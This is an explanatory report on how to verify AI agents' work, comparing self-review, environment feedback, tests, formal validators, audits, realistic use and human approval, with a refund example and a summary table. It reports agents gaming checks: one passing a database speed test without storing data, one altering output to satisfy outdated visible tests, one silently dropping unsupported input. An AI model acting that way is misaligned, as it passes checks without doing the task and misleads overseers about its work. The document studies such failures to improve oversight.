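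The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Hiding which model wrote the code did not prevent this, perhaps because a model repeated its own mistake when reviewing or preferred code in its own style.

Tests that models wrote from the specification alone were also a poor signal. They often rejected correct human code, and the share of wrong code they caught varied widely by model. Fable 5's tests caught 13% of it and GLM-5.2's caught 84%, though these figures come from only seven to 20 projects per model.

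### Feedback from the environment

The easiest outside information to get is the reply an agent receives when it acts, such as an error message or a rejected payment. It can reveal an execution mistake that causes a visible failure, or a flawed plan that breaks down partway. But bad data often arrives without an error message, and an action the agent never takes gets no reply.

Software tools can reveal more failures. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude agents to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The agents could run tools that report memory errors. In `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, one such tool found more than 200 cases where the program used memory before storing anything in it.

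The researchers then fed random input to the finished programs and to the human-written originals. This method, called fuzz testing, doesn't require interpreting the request, because a program fails only if it crashes or hangs. The originals had 19 distinct failures and the agents' versions had 5.

However, a program can pass a fuzz test by doing less. The original version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, could crash while handling characters outside the basic English set. The agents' version avoided this crash because it silently discarded such characters when a user typed them. The manual didn't mention character encoding, so the agents had no instruction to support these characters.

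Environment feedback requires little beyond computer time, although some of the fuzz tests ran for days. It can't detect a misread goal or a specification error if the unwanted action succeeds. For example, the payment system will process a refund whether the order arrived late or on time.

### Tests written by others

A test written by someone else adds a second reading of the request. If it also covers earlier requests, it can show the agent requirements that the current request leaves out. In 38.5% of the first failures in BOBA-Bench chains, the code passed every test of the new request but broke something that had worked before.

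In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add three markers that programmers could attach to a function. Each marker had to turn the function into a command when used alone, and the agent did this correctly. The next request was for a way to combine the markers. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the markers were recent and decided it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. Its own checks passed, and so did the hidden test for combining markers, but two hidden tests from the earlier request failed. A plan-consistency check would have passed this work, because the agent broke the old behaviour on purpose.

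A project's existing tests can provide some of this information. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent's code had passed a test that the agent chose to run. The patch also passed the hidden tests in 72% of runs where the agent had run the project test file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, compared with 60% where it had run other project tests or only its own script.

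Tests written by others can be too strict. *SWE-sweep* (2026) describes one test that requires the exact wording of an error message and another that requires a helper function the original developer happened to create. Both would reject equally correct repairs. In BOBA-Bench, a model re-examined suspicious failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to hidden tests that conflicted with the specification or required more than it did. No person checked these labels.

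Tests can also go out of date. In another BOBA-Bench chain, earlier requests had specified an output format without a colon, but two older tests still required one. Claude Fable 5 added the colon so that all the visible tests would pass, which made two hidden tests for the new format fail.

An agent can pass a weak test without doing the job. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a simple database. The new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test values were predictable, so the program could recalculate them whenever a test read them.

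Each run of BOBA-Bench's hidden tests cost an estimated $0.001, not counting the much larger cost of writing and maintaining them. Such tests probably also work better in this benchmark than elsewhere, because models wrote the requests from the tests and audited the wording until the two agreed. Ordinary tests may have little connection with what a person asks. If the tester has only the written request, the tests will usually repeat any specification error in it.

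### Formal validators

A formal validator can check every case that its description of the task allows, including cases that nobody thought to test. The experiments with VAL showed that it can reject a flawed plan before the agent acts. It can also catch a misread goal if someone other than the agent writes the formal goal. Otherwise, it will check the plan against the agent's misreading.

Besides the gap between what people want and the written requirements, Krentsel and colleagues identify a gap between the real world and its formal description. For example, a proof that data survives a crash may depend on the disk saving data in a way the actual disk does not. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often either gap causes a failure.

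A validator with the rule "late means delivered after the promised date" would reject the refund agent's list of 90 orders. Most of the work is in writing and maintaining the rules, so a validator makes more sense for refunds issued every month than for a single job.

### An independent reading of the request

Someone who reads the request without seeing the agent's plan might interpret it differently. In the refund example, a second person could list the late orders using the manager's message and the promised dates. Comparing that list with the agent's would expose the five-day rule, and a different data source might also reveal the split orders. This check repeats much of the agent's early work, and when the lists disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

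Shafique and colleagues had new agents, each starting with a clean context, compare the finished programs with their manuals. These audits were only partly independent, because the auditors also used the checklist, tests and design from earlier stages. In `less`, the program accepted 11 command-line options and then ignored them. Four audits missed the fault, and the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, because some tests checked only that it accepted an option. In `grep`, which searches text, a documented option was missing. Four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all missed this.

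The audits also raised false alarms. One auditor decided that `grep` should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. An agent made the change, and the next auditor noticed the mistake and had it reversed.

An independent reader may notice that a request is ambiguous but can't always resolve the ambiguity. Shafique and colleagues found contradictions within manuals, and cases where the original program or its tests disagreed with the manual. The agents were not allowed to run the original programs. When the documents didn't settle a question, a person ran the original on the same input and decided which behaviour to follow. In ordinary work, asking the person who made the request can resolve the ambiguity.

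### Realistic use

Realistic use tests whether a result does what people need, including things nobody wrote down as requirements. The clearest example in Shafique and colleagues' study is `make`, which follows a project's instructions to build a program from its source code. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

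The researchers then used the agents' version of `make` to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug. The agents had based both the program and most of its tests on the same manual, so they could overlook a feature in both. Building the kernel could reveal such gaps because its developers had written their build instructions for the original `make`, without any knowledge of the agents' checklist.

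Realistic use can reveal any of the four kinds of failure. But Shafique and colleagues did not sort the missing features by cause, so their results don't show how well realistic use detects each kind. It also reveals only the problems that users encounter and notice. A customer who is still owed money may complain, but one who gets an unexpected refund probably won't. By the time a complaint arrives, the agent may have made the same mistake many times.

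The firm could reduce the risk by running the agent on an earlier month, without sending any money, and comparing its list with the refunds that staff issued. This might expose the split orders and the five-day rule, and even the manager's unwritten exception if staff had followed it. The test would be less useful if staff had missed the same orders or if that month contained no split orders.

### Acceptance by the person who asked

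The person who requested the work knows best what they wanted, so they can catch a specification error that every document shares. Research on software maintainers comes close to measuring the value of this check. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, although they may not have reported the problem themselves.

The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

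Some of these patches were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The style faults resemble specification errors, because bug reports rarely include a project's standards. But the request did cover fixing the problem, so the tests should have caught the patches that didn't fix it. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

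Approval can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes by coding agents that maintainers had accepted as speed improvements. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. It is hard to tell how fast a patch runs by reading it, so these maintainers needed a measurement as well as their own judgement.

Reviewers may also become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also reading less closely.

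People don't always know what they want until they see a result. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that someone might not think to require sign-off on large refunds until an agent has paid one. Asking for acceptance before an irreversible action gives the person a chance to change the request, though it takes their time and adds some delay.

A person's check also depends on what the person is shown. A manager who sees only 60 order numbers has no reason to object. If the list also gives the promised date, the delivery date and the cause of each delay, the manager can spot the five-day rule and the 20 delays that were not the firm's fault. The manager still can't spot the split orders, because the list omits them.

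### The checks applied to the refund example

The table shows when each check would catch the four refund errors. M means researchers measured this type of check on this kind of failure, P means they measured it on a mixture of failures, and R means the entry rests on reasoning alone. Nobody has tested the refund example, so the conditions listed for it come from reasoning even where the entry is marked M or P.

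The M entries are based on three results from earlier sections: Jia and colleagues' test of a judge that looked for departures from plans, Zhu and colleagues' comparison of expected and actual results, and the experiments with VAL. The P entries are based on BOBA-Bench, Shafique and colleagues' audits and software builds, and METR's reviews by maintainers.

| Check | Ten listed refunds unpaid (execution slip) | 12 split orders missing from the list (flawed plan) | "Late" read as more than five days (misread goal) | 20 delays not the firm's fault (specification error) |
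|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-consistency check | Yes (M) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Feedback from the environment | If the payment system rejected them (M) | No, because every payment succeeds (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Tests written by others | If a test covers every refund due (P) | If a test includes a split order (P) | If a test uses the promised dates (P) | Only if the tester knows about the exception (R) |
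| Formal validator | If it checks the payment records (R) | If its data include split orders (M) | If someone else defined "late" (R) | Only if its rules include the exception (R) |
| Independent reading | If the reader sees the payments (P) | If the reader uses other data (P) | If the reader uses the promised dates (P) | Only if the reader asks about causes (R) |
| Realistic use | If unpaid customers complain (P) | If unpaid customers complain (P) | If customers who were wrongly left out complain (R) | Unlikely, because overpaid customers rarely complain (R) |
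| Acceptance by the manager | If the manager sees the payments (P) | If the manager knows that orders are missing (P) | If the list shows the promised dates (P) | If the list shows the cause of each delay (P) |
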